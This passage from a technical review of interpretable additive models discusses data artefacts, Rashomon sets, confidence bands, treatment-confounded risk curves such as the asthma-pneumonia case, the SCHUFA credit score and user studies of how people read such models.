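The income data, from the 1994 US census, have larger groups. Removing race from the EBM raised the loss by 0.15% overall and by 5.6% for the 311 people in the census category for American Indians and Eskimos. This is more convincing, though the evidence is still limited. The best-first EBM's loss was 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "Other". Race explains little of that increase, because removing it from the ordinary EBM raised this group's loss by only 1%.

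The same data show a weakness of comparing models by AUC. The best-first EBM had nearly the same AUC as the ordinary EBM (92.8% against 93.0%), but its loss was 5.3% higher. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it may not reflect errors in the predicted probabilities.

### Sudden drops in intensive care

The MIMIC-II dataset describes 24,508 intensive care patients by 17 attributes. One is the PF ratio, which measures how well oxygen passes from the air into a patient's blood. In the EBM's curve for this ratio, the risk of death drops sharply at 332. Chang and colleagues traced the drop to missing data. Doctors usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A large group of low-risk patients therefore sits at one point in the middle of the curve.

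The fused lasso also shows the drop. A smooth spline can't fall and recover at a single value, so it bends between 300 and 600 and underestimates the risk of patients whose measured ratio was in that range. The spline looks more plausible than the EBM but is more misleading, because nothing in its shape would prompt anyone to check the data.

An analyst can avoid the problem by giving missing values their own code. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) coded missing bilirubin tests as −5, so that the EBM gave those patients a separate step. Because the curve is centred, that step should have a height of about zero if values go missing purely by chance. They turned this into a significance test, which detected non-random gaps in simulated data about 90% of the time, whereas Little's test, a standard method, always detected them. With the EBM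 version, though, a reader can also see how much the risk of patients with missing values differs from the average.

In the second finding, the tree-based curves dip near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, while the splines and the fused lasso show no dips there. Chang and colleagues think doctors lower patients' risk by treating them more aggressively above these thresholds.

### Tests with known curves

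Nobody knows the true curves for real patients, so the researchers also made datasets whose true curves they knew. They kept the attributes of six real datasets, trained a GAM on each, and used its curves to generate new outcomes. Doing this with an EBM, XGBoost, splines, the fused lasso and logistic regression gave 30 datasets. They then trained all the methods on the new outcomes and measured the average distance between the learned and true curves.

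Each method did best on curves generated by the same kind of method. For example, splines recovered the blood pressure curve well when a spline had generated the outcomes and badly when the fused lasso had, and the reverse was true of the fused lasso. Since an analyst doesn't know which kind of curve produced the real outcomes, Chang and colleagues scored each method by its worst result across the five generators. On each generated dataset, the method closest to the true curves scored 100 and the furthest scored 0. Averaged over the six original datasets, the worst-case scores were 53.8 for the fused lasso, 52.2 for XGBoost, 38.1 for the EBM and 35.1 for splines.

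These scores are relative, so 53.8 doesn't mean that a curve is 53.8% right. The EBM's higher average also depends mainly on one dataset. Splines scored higher on four of the six datasets but did very badly on the pneumonia data (3.6, against 40.0).

When the true curve for blood pressure was a smooth spline, the tree-based methods still drew a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Treatment can't have caused these, because a formula had generated the outcomes. The generated data keep the patients' real blood pressures, so their distribution may make trees more likely to split there. Doctors' treatment thresholds could still explain part of the dips in the real data. Comparing the size of the dips in the real and generated data would show how much treatment could explain.

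#### The case for trees

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs. They ranked five methods on six properties and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. The EBM scored 12.5, XGBoost 13, the fused lasso 17, splines 22 and logistic regression 25.5.

Of the six properties, only worst-case fidelity and bias directly measure how closely a method follows the truth. Bias was estimated on the real datasets by training a method on several random halves of the training data, averaging the predictions, and measuring the remaining error. XGBoost does best on these two properties together, followed by the fused lasso, and the EBM ties with splines. The EBM comes first overall because of its accuracy, feature density, and ability to show anomalies such as the drop at 332, and because its accuracy is a comparatively good guide to its fidelity.

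The recommendation is well supported for finding errors in data, since a spline can't show a drop at a single value. But the evidence favours XGBoost and the fused lasso over the EBM for recovering the true curve. The researchers also note that they left out the small datasets common in spline research, where smoothing might make up for the lack of cases.

### Exploring all the good models

An analyst can study every model that is nearly as accurate as the best instead of choosing one, much as robust ordinal regression uses every value function compatible with a person's answers. Researchers call this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), noise makes such sets larger because analysts have to use simpler models, and more of those models are about equally good. For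 GAMs, *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that one good model may use a few attributes with complicated curves and another may use many attributes with simple ones.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, found a way to describe this set for GAMs whose curves are staircases with few steps:

1. Fit the best model, with a penalty on the number of steps. Let w* be the list of its step heights and L* its loss.
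2. Choose a limit θ on the loss, such as 1% above L*. Near the best model, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the acceptable heights w fill an ellipsoid:

   ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L*

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the ellipsoid to make it as large as possible while keeping nearly all the models inside it within the limit. Setting neighbouring heights equal extends the method to models with fewer steps. This cuts a slice through the ellipsoid and takes less than a thousandth of a second, whereas computing a new ellipsoid takes 300 to 1,100 seconds.

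With a limit of 1%, models drawn from the set predicted new cases nearly as well as the best model. Their average AUC was 0.802 against 0.803 on MIMIC-II, and 0.742 against 0.748 on COMPAS. With a limit of 10%, the average AUC on COMPAS fell to 0.704.

Some conclusions hold for every model in the set, which makes them more secure than conclusions from a single training run. For each attribute, a program can find the lowest and highest importance scores across the set. On a dataset about diabetes in 768 women, glucose is the most important attribute in every good model.

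The set also lets people edit curves while knowing how much accuracy they lose. The diabetes model's curve for blood pressure has a jump at about 60. Zhong and colleagues took 0.04 seconds to find a good model in which the curve only falls. They also tried two specific ways of flattening the jump, but neither gave a model in the set, and the closest good models kept a small jump. Experts can therefore see how far they can correct a curve while keeping the model accurate, which editing a finished model by hand doesn't show.

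#### The drop at 332 again

Zhong and colleagues also examined the PF ratio in MIMIC-II, where their best model's curve drops deeply at about 330. They drew 10,000 models from the set, and the curve jumped down at that point in 7,012 of them and up in some of the others. They also found a good model with no jump there.

They point out that the step contains only 0.012% of the patients, about three people. By the formula above, if the other heights stay fixed, the distance one height can move is inversely proportional to the square root of the share of cases on its step. A step with 0.012% of the patients can therefore move almost 30 times as far as a step with 10% of them and similar risk.

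This is hard to reconcile with the missing-data explanation, which Zhong and colleagues also accept. If many unmeasured patients had been given the value 332, the step containing that value should contain many patients. Perhaps the jump they examined is on a narrow step next to that one. Checking how many patients have a value of exactly 332 would help settle the question.

The figure of 7,012 out of 10,000 also does not mean there is a 70% chance that the drop is real. The researchers sampled the ellipsoid uniformly, and in many dimensions almost all of an ellipsoid's volume is near its surface. The sample therefore consists mostly of models whose loss is close to the limit. With 40 step heights, half of the sampled models have at least 97% of the extra loss that the limit allows.

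The set contains only step functions, so it can't show what curves a spline would produce. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the idea to several kinds of model and their settings. In one of its examples, a regression with 30 cases, fitting one kind of model with many different penalties finds only part of the near-optimal set. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) more simply compares the effect curves of whichever trained models come within a tolerance of the best. This is easy with any software, but the range of curves it finds depends on which models the analyst happened to train.

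### Confidence bands for EBM curves

The usual error bands on EBM plots come from retraining on resampled data. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, wanted bands with a mathematical guarantee that don't require retraining. They changed the boosting step so that each curve is an average of its trees instead of a sum. In round b, with learning rate λ,

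new curve = ((b − 1)/b) × old curve + (λ/b) × new tree

Averaging shrinks the curves to λ/(1 + λ) of their proper size, so the program scales them back up at the end. (A second version of the algorithm leaves an attribute's own curve out when computing its residuals, and avoids the shrinkage.) After many rounds, the height of a curve at x settles down to a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes, Σ rᵢ(x)yᵢ. If the noise in each outcome has a standard deviation of σ, a 95% confidence band is, apart from any rescaling,

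height ± 1.96 σ √(Σ rᵢ(x)²)

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The true relationship is additive, with no interactions.
- The true curves have limited slopes, so they contain no jumps.
- The outcome is a number, and its noise has the same variance in every case. Yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or reoffending, are left for future work.
- The joint density of the attributes stays between two positive constants, so no combination of values within their range is missing.
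- The trees' splits don't depend on the outcomes used to set their heights, and the way they split settles down as training goes on.
- Different attributes' trees don't smooth the data in nearly the same way. For the second version of the algorithm, a measure of this overlap must be below 1.

Fang and colleagues measured the overlap on six datasets and found it was below 0.01 on five, including the California house prices, but 1.61 on the breast cancer data, which have 30 attributes. The assumption about jumps is a bigger problem, because jumps are a main reason for using trees. The theory wouldn't cover a real drop like the one at 332, even if the outcome were numeric.

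#### How often the intervals were right

In the main simulation, 1,000 cases had between 5 and 20 attributes, all of which affected the outcome. The table compares the second version of the algorithm with an ordinary EBM retrained on 250 resamples. Coverage should be 95%.

| Attributes | Coverage, resampled EBM | Coverage, new method | Width, resampled EBM | Width, new method | RMSE, resampled EBM | RMSE, new method |
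|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 95% | 0.39 | 2.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 37% | 95% | 0.55 | 3.07 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 45% | 95% | 0.68 | 3.52 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 51% | 95% | 0.80 | 3.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Fang and colleagues' conclusion that resampling gives intervals that are far too narrow may rest on an unfair comparison. They report coverage for the whole prediction, not for each curve, and it appears from the figures to be how often an interval contained an individual noisy outcome. With five attributes, the resampled intervals extend 0.19 either side of the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed with an RMSE of 0.51, about 29% of them are that small, which matches the reported coverage. Most of that RMSE is probably noise, since going from 5 curves to 20 raised it only to 0.58.

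Resampling an EBM shows how much its average prediction varies, so there is no reason to expect the resulting interval to contain 95% of individual outcomes. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether the ordinary bands around EBM curves are too narrow. The new method's wide intervals partly reflect its larger prediction errors, which also grow faster as attributes are added.

On four real datasets with 95 to 127 attributes, the new method's coverage was again about 95%. This must be coverage of outcomes, because the true curves are unknown. In a more relevant test, a simulation with four known curves, each attribute's band reportedly had good coverage. Repeating that test with correlated attributes would be useful, because their individual curves are the hardest to estimate.

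### Why a band doesn't cover the choice of method

A confidence band estimates how much a curve would change if someone collected new data of the same kind and retrained the model with the same algorithm, settings and attributes.

Fang and colleagues' results illustrate the limitation. They predicted people's weight with their method and with a standard EBM, and the two models' curves roughly agreed except for gender. They argue that the effect should be higher for men. This argument relies on outside knowledge and isn't conclusive, because men are also taller. If height is in the model, the height curve should already account for much of the difference in weight between men and women.

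In the example with two correlated attributes, the slopes of 0.40 and 0 come from exact correlations, as if the analyst had unlimited data. If training always stopped at the same accuracy, resampling would give the same slopes every time, so the bands would have no width and would miss the true slopes of 0.50 and 0.10. The same is true of the bands for the method that takes turns.

More data narrows the band but doesn't necessarily bring the methods' curves closer together. In Fang and colleagues' theory, eight times as many cases halve the band's width. But if a best-first EBM makes little use of race in every resample, its band for race will be narrow and lie around zero, however large the dataset.

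A band also leaves out error from the choice of attributes. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the EBM for COMPAS, the model's overall loss rose by only 0.1%. The smaller model has no curve for race, so it has no band to show uncertainty about race's effect. Part of that effect may have moved into other attributes' curves, but their bands show only how those curves vary within the smaller model.

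Plotting the curves from several algorithms together is a simple way to reveal some of this uncertainty, but the curves can agree and still be wrong. The pneumonia records have zeros in place of normal heart rates, which leaves a gap in the normal range. The EBM that Chen and colleagues trained on these records adds 0.22 to the risk score across that gap, compared with −0.04 at zero. They expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make much the same mistake, because most models fill a gap by interpolating between the values on either side.

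## Field records in which a correct curve gives bad advice

The missing heart rates in the pneumonia records were a flaw in the data that hospitals could have avoided by recording normal values. The asthma pattern in the same records is harder to deal with because the records are accurate. A model that predicts deaths in those hospitals should give patients with asthma a lower risk, but this makes it dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit.

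### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project chose logistic regression anyway. A less accurate system of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the networks had almost certainly learned it too. Caruana and colleagues recount that the researchers knew several ways to fix the networks' predictions for asthma but worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also get unusually aggressive treatment, which could lead a network to recommend sending them home.

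Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, training a GA²M on 9,847 patients and testing it on 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died. The model used 46 attributes and ten pairs of attributes. The table gives its AUC on the test data and results from a second study, on hospital readmission within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
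|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The asthma pattern appeared again in the GA²M. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) later estimated from the same records that asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. For a patient with a 10% risk, a 20% cut in the odds lowers the risk to about 8%.

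Going straight to intensive care only partly explains the asthma result. Caruana (2017) adds in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that people with asthma often seek help sooner. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care also explains the results for lung disease and chest pain.

An invented example shows how treatment can reverse a curve.

| | Share in intensive care | Death rate in intensive care | Death rate in ordinary care | Death rate overall |
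|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 6% | 18% | 7.2% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

Asthma raises the death rate by half under either kind of care. But a model without an attribute for care can only fit the last column, where asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.49. If a hospital admits only patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, it will send the asthmatics home, where their risk is likely to be 18% or more. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the model's estimate more precise but would not correct the advice.

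Adding intensive care as an attribute would fix this example, because only asthma affects who gets intensive care in it. In practice, doctors also send people to intensive care because they look very ill, and much of what a doctor sees never reaches the records. The curve for intensive care could then make it appear to kill people.

The pneumonia data also contain no direct evidence about who would have been safe at home, because all of the patients had already been admitted. According to Lengerich and colleagues, the data cover inpatients at 78 hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988.

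The model is still suitable for some uses. A health insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and the asthma curve is correct for that purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana considers the pneumonia model good for insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Editing the asthma curve

Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert either set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Both edits are quick in an additive model. Because the curves are centred, removing a curve leaves the average score unchanged.

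Deleting the asthma attribute before training shifts its effect onto correlated attributes. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and 60% of them wheeze, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that in a model with both attributes, asthma contributes −0.22 and wheezing contributes nothing. About 40% of the people who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of those who don't, so a model without the asthma attribute will give wheezing a contribution about 0.08 lower than not wheezing. Wheezing then looks protective, even for patients without asthma, and a reader is unlikely to guess why.

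Caruana therefore advises analysts to keep such attributes during training and "let model become as biased as it can be", then edit the result. This is good advice, but it relies on the asthma curve capturing the whole effect. If training stops early, some of it could end up in the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease, or in a heat map, and would remain after the edit. A useful check would have been to compare an edited model's predictions for asthmatics with its predictions for similar patients, but Caruana and colleagues don't report this comparison.

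Zero is the wrong value even if the edit removes the whole effect. In the invented example, asthma raises the log-odds by roughly 0.45 when care is the same, while the learned curve lowers them by 0.49. Setting the curve to zero corrects only about half of the error, and the rest of the correction has to come from medical knowledge or other data. A test set can't help choose the value because the asthmatics in it also received intensive care, so the original curve will usually predict their outcomes best.

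A more serious problem is that experts edit only the curves that look wrong. Suppose very low blood pressure adds 1.0 to an untreated patient's risk score, and treatment lowers the score by 0.6. The curve then shows +0.4. Doctors expect low blood pressure to be dangerous, so nobody questions the curve, even though it understates the danger to an untreated patient by more than half.

Editing is still better than leaving a known danger in the model, and people might never have found it in an unreadable model. But correcting a few suspicious curves doesn't make a model safe for deciding which patients to send home. That would require evidence about patients who received less care, and Caruana and colleagues point out that withholding care to get it is usually unethical.

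### Patients who return within 30 days

In the second, much larger study, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on 195,901 patients who left a hospital in 2011 and 2012, and tested it on 100,823 patients from 2013. About 9% returned within 30 days. The model used 3,956 attributes, including test results, drugs and earlier visits, and was about as accurate as boosted trees.

The model has 4,456 terms, too many to read, so the researchers sorted the contributions for individual patients and looked at the largest. One patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. For another patient with a similar prediction, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including prednisone and several used in chemotherapy.

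Those six contributions add up to 1.54, which multiplies the odds of returning by 4.7. (The paper says they triple the odds.) But the patient's score is almost 5 above the score that corresponds to the average return rate, so the six largest terms explain less than a third of the difference. The rest is spread over thousands of curves. A short list of reasons can therefore leave out most of the explanation even when each contribution is exact.

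Treating the list as advice would also be a mistake. Prednisone contributes +0.33, so entering a lower dose would probably reduce the predicted risk, but withholding the drug could harm the patient. The researchers interpret the doses as signs of a cancer that isn't responding well to treatment. They say that the model is not causal and that experts have to work out why a high dose goes with a high risk.

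The curve for age can also mislead. Age is one of the important attributes in the pneumonia model, with a range of about 0.6, but being over 90 adds only 0.03 in the readmission model. The different outcomes may partly explain this, as may hospitals' efforts not to discharge people who are likely to return. But Caruana and colleagues also mention that thousands of more specific attributes are available to explain the risk. If old age makes people ill and the model already includes their illnesses, the age curve will show little of age's effect.

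### An effect that runs through another attribute

Suppose a salty diet raises blood pressure by 10 points, and every 10 points add 0.3 to a person's stroke risk score. Salt adds another 0.1 in other ways, so eating less salt would lower the score by 0.4.

When a model includes both salt and blood pressure, the contribution of salt is 0.1, because the model compares people who have the same blood pressure. If the analyst drops blood pressure from the model, the contribution of salt rises to about 0.4. Both numbers are correct, but only the larger one measures what people would gain by changing their diet. A reader who sees only the smaller one might wrongly conclude that diet hardly matters.

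So even without any hidden causes, the list of attributes determines what a curve means. Before reading a difference between two points on a curve as the effect of changing that attribute, an analyst has to assume all of the following:

- The model includes everything that influences both the attribute and the outcome. In hospital records, this includes the signs of illness that led doctors to choose a treatment.
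- The model leaves out anything that the attribute changes on its way to the outcome, as salt changes blood pressure. Otherwise the curve shows at most the remaining effect.
- The way people got into the records doesn't distort the comparison. For example, if doctors admit mild cases only when the patient has asthma, asthmatics in a hospital will look healthier than other patients even if everyone gets the same care.
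- Otherwise similar cases have different values of the attribute, so there is something to compare.
- The change has a definite meaning. A drug and a severe loss of blood both lower blood pressure, with very different results.
- The additive form is right, and the data determine the curve well.

These assumptions rarely hold for all the curves in a model at once. An analyst should leave blood pressure out to estimate the total effect of salt, but needs to include it to estimate its own effect. That second model should usually include salt too, since salt may affect both blood pressure and strokes. Someone who wants a causal answer should therefore choose one attribute and build the model around it, instead of interpreting every curve in a predictive model as causal.

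### Jumps at round numbers

Treatment that hides how dangerous an illness is can also cause a visible jump in a risk curve. Caruana and colleagues noticed small jumps in pneumonia risk at ages 67 and 86. They suggested that retirement might explain the first, since it changes people's activity and health insurance. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though the error bars are wider there and the jump could be an artefact.

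Lengerich and colleagues searched systematically for such marks, in work they had presented earlier in *Death by Round Numbers* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022). They reason that the danger of an illness usually grows smoothly as a test result gets worse, but doctors often start treatment at a memorable number. If the treatment works and every doctor starts it at that number, the risk of death drops suddenly there. If doctors follow the threshold loosely, the risk peaks and then declines, so the sickest patients can appear safer than moderately sick ones.

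They used the pneumonia records and three successive versions of the MIMIC intensive care data from a single hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. The search has three steps:

1. Train an EBM on each dataset, with 100 resamples for the error bands.
2. At each step in a curve, replace the jump with a straight line between the neighbouring values. Compare how probable the recorded outcomes are with and without the jump.
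3. Find the places where a curve stops rising and starts to fall. Ignore valleys, because a healthy range in the middle normally produces one.

The table shows some of the main curves. A dash means that the researchers report no matching treatment rates.

| Attribute | Records | What happens to the risk of death | What happens to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function | Newest MIMIC | Highest at 3–5 mg/dL, much lower above that | Continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and at 6 |
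| Sodium | All three MIMIC versions | Rises above 145 mEq/L, falls from 150 | Patients get more water and electrolytes |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Oldest MIMIC | Rises steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then stays level up to 100 | – |
| Age | All three MIMIC versions | Higher from 80 | – |
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Jumps up when pressure falls below 80 mmHg | – |

The model predicts a lower risk for patients with sodium above 155 than for patients at 145, although such a high level is dangerous. Someone who used the curve to set treatment targets might leave sodium that high untreated.

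The treatment rates are the best evidence that doctors' decisions cause these shapes. In all three datasets, the sodium curve turns down at about the level where patients start to get more fluids. The match for creatinine is less exact. Dialysis first becomes more common at 3, but the risk is highest between 3 and 5, and only the second increase in dialysis fits the later decline in risk. Long-term kidney failure might also explain the decline, because patients who have it can have very high creatinine even when they are in intensive care for something less dangerous than sudden kidney failure.

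Blood pressure is harder to explain this way. If doctors started an effective treatment at 80, the risk should drop on the sicker side of that threshold, but it rises. In the researchers' simulations, treatment can raise the risk if it begins too early, but they offer no evidence that this happened here. Boosted trees also sometimes produce jumps where the true curve is smooth, as Chang and colleagues found with generated outcomes.

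The eight simulated cases combine four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of a threshold. They show that thresholds can produce jumps and peaks, but other causes may produce the same shapes.

Changes over time provide some further support. The steep rise for urea nitrogen is much weaker in newer records, and earlier jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out. Lengerich and colleagues think better treatment probably explains the first change. However, the models for different periods may not adjust for the same attributes, because they used any attribute available in at least two of the datasets. If a newer model includes an extra measure of kidney function, that measure could account for part of the effect earlier attributed to urea nitrogen.

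A jump at a round number is therefore a good reason to look at how doctors treat patients on either side of it. The number may have no special biological meaning. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* argues that a published cut-off is often little more than the middle of the group studied. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that starting dialysis at lower creatinine levels might save lives, but acknowledge that prospective studies are needed to establish cause and effect.

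### Stronger shaking, less sliding

A correct description can also be bad advice about buildings and land. Hsiao and colleagues trained an EBM on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict whether the ground at a site slid sideways by at least 30 cm. The data cover 7,291 sites, of which 3,055 slid. The five attributes are groundwater depth, strength of shaking, height above sea level, slope and distance to the nearest river.

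Like the curve for shallow groundwater, the curve for shaking contradicts physics. It is positive between about 0.42 and 0.51 g (where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity), then becomes strongly negative. An engineer who used the model to plan for a stronger earthquake could conclude that more shaking would keep the ground in place.

Every site in the data went through the same earthquake, so the strength of shaking varied only with location. Sites with the strongest shaking may also have had firmer soil, which the model doesn't include. Intensive care was a similar hidden cause in the asthma example, but here the researchers are guessing at the cause. Random forests and XGBoost learned a similar pattern, so changing the algorithm wouldn't have solved the problem.

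To draw the S-shaped replacements for the groundwater and shaking curves, the researchers took 100 evenly spaced points on each original, discarded those that conflicted with physics and fitted the rest. They changed the three heat maps as follows:

1. Add the new curves of the two attributes to get a replacement map.
2. Stretch or shrink its values so that the highest and lowest match those of the original map.
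3. Copy a cell from the replacement into the original wherever the two differ by more than 40% of the original map's range.

In the map for groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the cells.

The loss of accuracy came from false alarms, which rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites. The share of missed slides fell only slightly, from 13.2% to 12.8%. The edited model corrected 56 of the original model's mistakes and made 109 new ones.

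Site 2639 is one of the sites that the model gets wrong only after the edit. It is 90 metres from a river and had strong shaking but did not slide. The heat map for distance and shaking contributes −3.7 in the original model, which predicts the site correctly, and +3.2 in the edited model, which does not. Hsiao and colleagues prefer the edited model's explanation because it agrees with physics, and they suspect that the original was right for the wrong reason.

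They are probably right about the direction of the change, but its size doesn't come from physics. Moving from −3.7 to +3.2 multiplies the odds of a slide by about 1,000. The size of the new contribution depends on the range of the original map, which the model learned from the same records that produced the implausible pattern. The replacement also puts the sum of two curves into a term meant for interactions. Those curves are already in the model, so some of the effect of distance and shaking is counted twice, which could explain some of the false alarms.

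The original model also included a heat map for height and shaking, which was its most important term. The researchers left it unchanged because they had no clear physical expectation for height, so any compensation for missing soil data in that map remains in the edited model. There is little reason to trust either model's prediction of what stronger shaking would do, although the edited model's prediction at least goes in a sensible direction.

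### A credit score with public points

The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates its score by adding up points for twelve attributes, and anyone can look up how many points each attribute contributes. The score runs from 100 to 999, where higher is better. It came into use on 17 March 2026 and replaced a score based on about 250 pieces of data, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. The table gives the main steps for five of the attributes.

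| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 for none; 100 for one just settled, 135 after one year, 152 after two |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 for none, 82 for one, 44 for two, 0 for three or more |
| Time at current address | 0 in the first months, 63 at ten years, 75 at 15, 94 at 20 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 under three months, 12 at one year, 49 at ten, 69 at 20; 18 with no contract |
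| Mortgage | 55 with one, 0 without |

A person who moves house after 20 years loses 94 points, almost as many as the 112 that separate a clean record from a default settled two years ago. SCHUFA justifies the points for address by saying that people who have moved recently are more likely to get into payment difficulties. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow that moving causes the difficulties. Someone who turns down a better-paid job in another city to protect their score could end up less able to pay.

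The points for a mortgage have a similar explanation. SCHUFA says that banks check mortgage applicants especially carefully and that those who get a mortgage usually have stable finances. The mortgage is evidence of stable finances, but taking on a large debt to gain 55 points would not make a person's finances stable.

Opening a first current account with an overdraft lowers a person's SCHUFA score by 53 points across two attributes, although an account is a normal first step towards managing money. SCHUFA gives 18 points to people without any bank contract because they have no account to overdraw, and they lose these points when they get a new contract. They lose another 35 because SCHUFA counts the new account as an inquiry or transaction.

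Some people read the points as advice. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv, describes complaints made to advice centres between March and May 2026. People objected to losing points for moving or for switching to a cheaper bank, and some felt forced to make such decisions with the score in mind. One asked what their flat had to do with their finances. vzbv acknowledges that these cases can't show how common such reactions are, because they were chosen for being striking.

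Waiting to switch banks can be sensible for someone about to apply for a loan, because the points describe exactly how the score will change and the lender will see the same score. The advice is bad only for a person who wants to become better at paying bills, or for a lender who assumes that a customer with more points has become better at paying them. If many people delay moves and keep old accounts to protect their scores, these attributes may also become less useful for predicting who will pay.

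## Experiments with people who read the curves

The complaints about SCHUFA's score show that people act on what they read in an additive model, but not whether they read it correctly. Experiments can test this if they measure separately whether a reader finds a curve easy to follow, can use it to work out the model's output, notices when the model is faulty, and makes better decisions with its help. Researchers have tested all four, and people who do well on one often do badly on another.

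### Data scientists looking for faults

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed eleven data scientists at a large technology company as each examined a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six saw a GAM's curves, and five saw SHAP plots of a LightGBM model that was about as accurate. The researchers had prepared six common problems for the participants to find. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

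Four of the eleven noticed the spike. Three noticed that two attributes held the same information about education, and only one noticed that three job categories were really the same category. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but the researchers had asked them about that directly. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of doubt counted as finding one. They rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

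Eleven people are too few for a comparison of GAMs with SHAP, so the researchers also surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. They randomly assigned each person to see either GAM or SHAP plots, in either normal or scrambled form. To scramble the plots, they rearranged the attribute names so that the least important attributes appeared to matter most.

People who read the GAM plots answered more questions about them correctly, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. This is evidence for one software package over another, because the underlying models and the plot designs also differed.

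People who saw scrambled plots considered the model less reasonable, especially if they had GAM plots. But they rated it about as ready for deployment as everyone else, and few people in any group said they suspected a problem. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model. Those with more machine-learning experience, and those who read the plots more accurately, were less willing.

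The survey also asked what the axes meant. For the GAM curves and the matching SHAP plots, 1.9% of participants explained the score axis accurately, and another 7.5% explained it partly. A further 43% only repeated the label, though some of them may have known more than they wrote. Almost half got it wrong. Across the different kinds of plot, people who answered wrongly often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the recorded outcome. Someone who makes this mistake with a GAM will read a contribution of zero as a prediction of zero.

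### Doctors reviewing risk curves

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to review a model of deaths in intensive care. After a ten-minute video, each doctor worked through four per-attribute curves and four heat maps, half of which contradicted medical knowledge. The study had no comparison group.

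The doctors read values off the plots correctly 91% of the time. They also answered 83% of yes-or-no questions correctly, such as whether a breathing rate of around 20 per minute carries the lowest risk. They did about as well on heat maps as on curves, and on implausible plots as on plausible ones. Their median rating of how well they understood a plot was "certain", the second-highest of seven options.

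These questions test whether someone can read a plot, and a doctor could answer all of them correctly without knowing what the score means. The questionnaire gives the risk in "log10-odds", but the researchers convert the model's base score of −2.48 to a probability of 7.7%, which is correct only for natural logarithms. If the plots used the same scale as the base score, the label was wrong, and a contribution of −0.154 would lower the odds of death by 14%, not by 30% as the label implies.

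The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would keep each plot in the model. The doctors' agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some kept most of the plots and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only the plots that matched their medical knowledge. The researchers had expected disagreement, and a sample of twelve doctors from one department can't show how common it is. But such disagreement is a problem for the kind of editing that Caruana and colleagues suggest for the asthma curve, because a hospital's final model could depend on which doctor reviewed it.

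### How much effort a curve takes

The doctors' most common complaints included faint heat maps and risks that fluctuate with small changes in an attribute. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) measures this kind of complexity by cutting a curve into "visual chunks" at its turning points, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. The method reduces the total number of chunks by smoothing some curves, straightening others and leaving some attributes out. It shows the straight lines as marks on a single chart of slopes.

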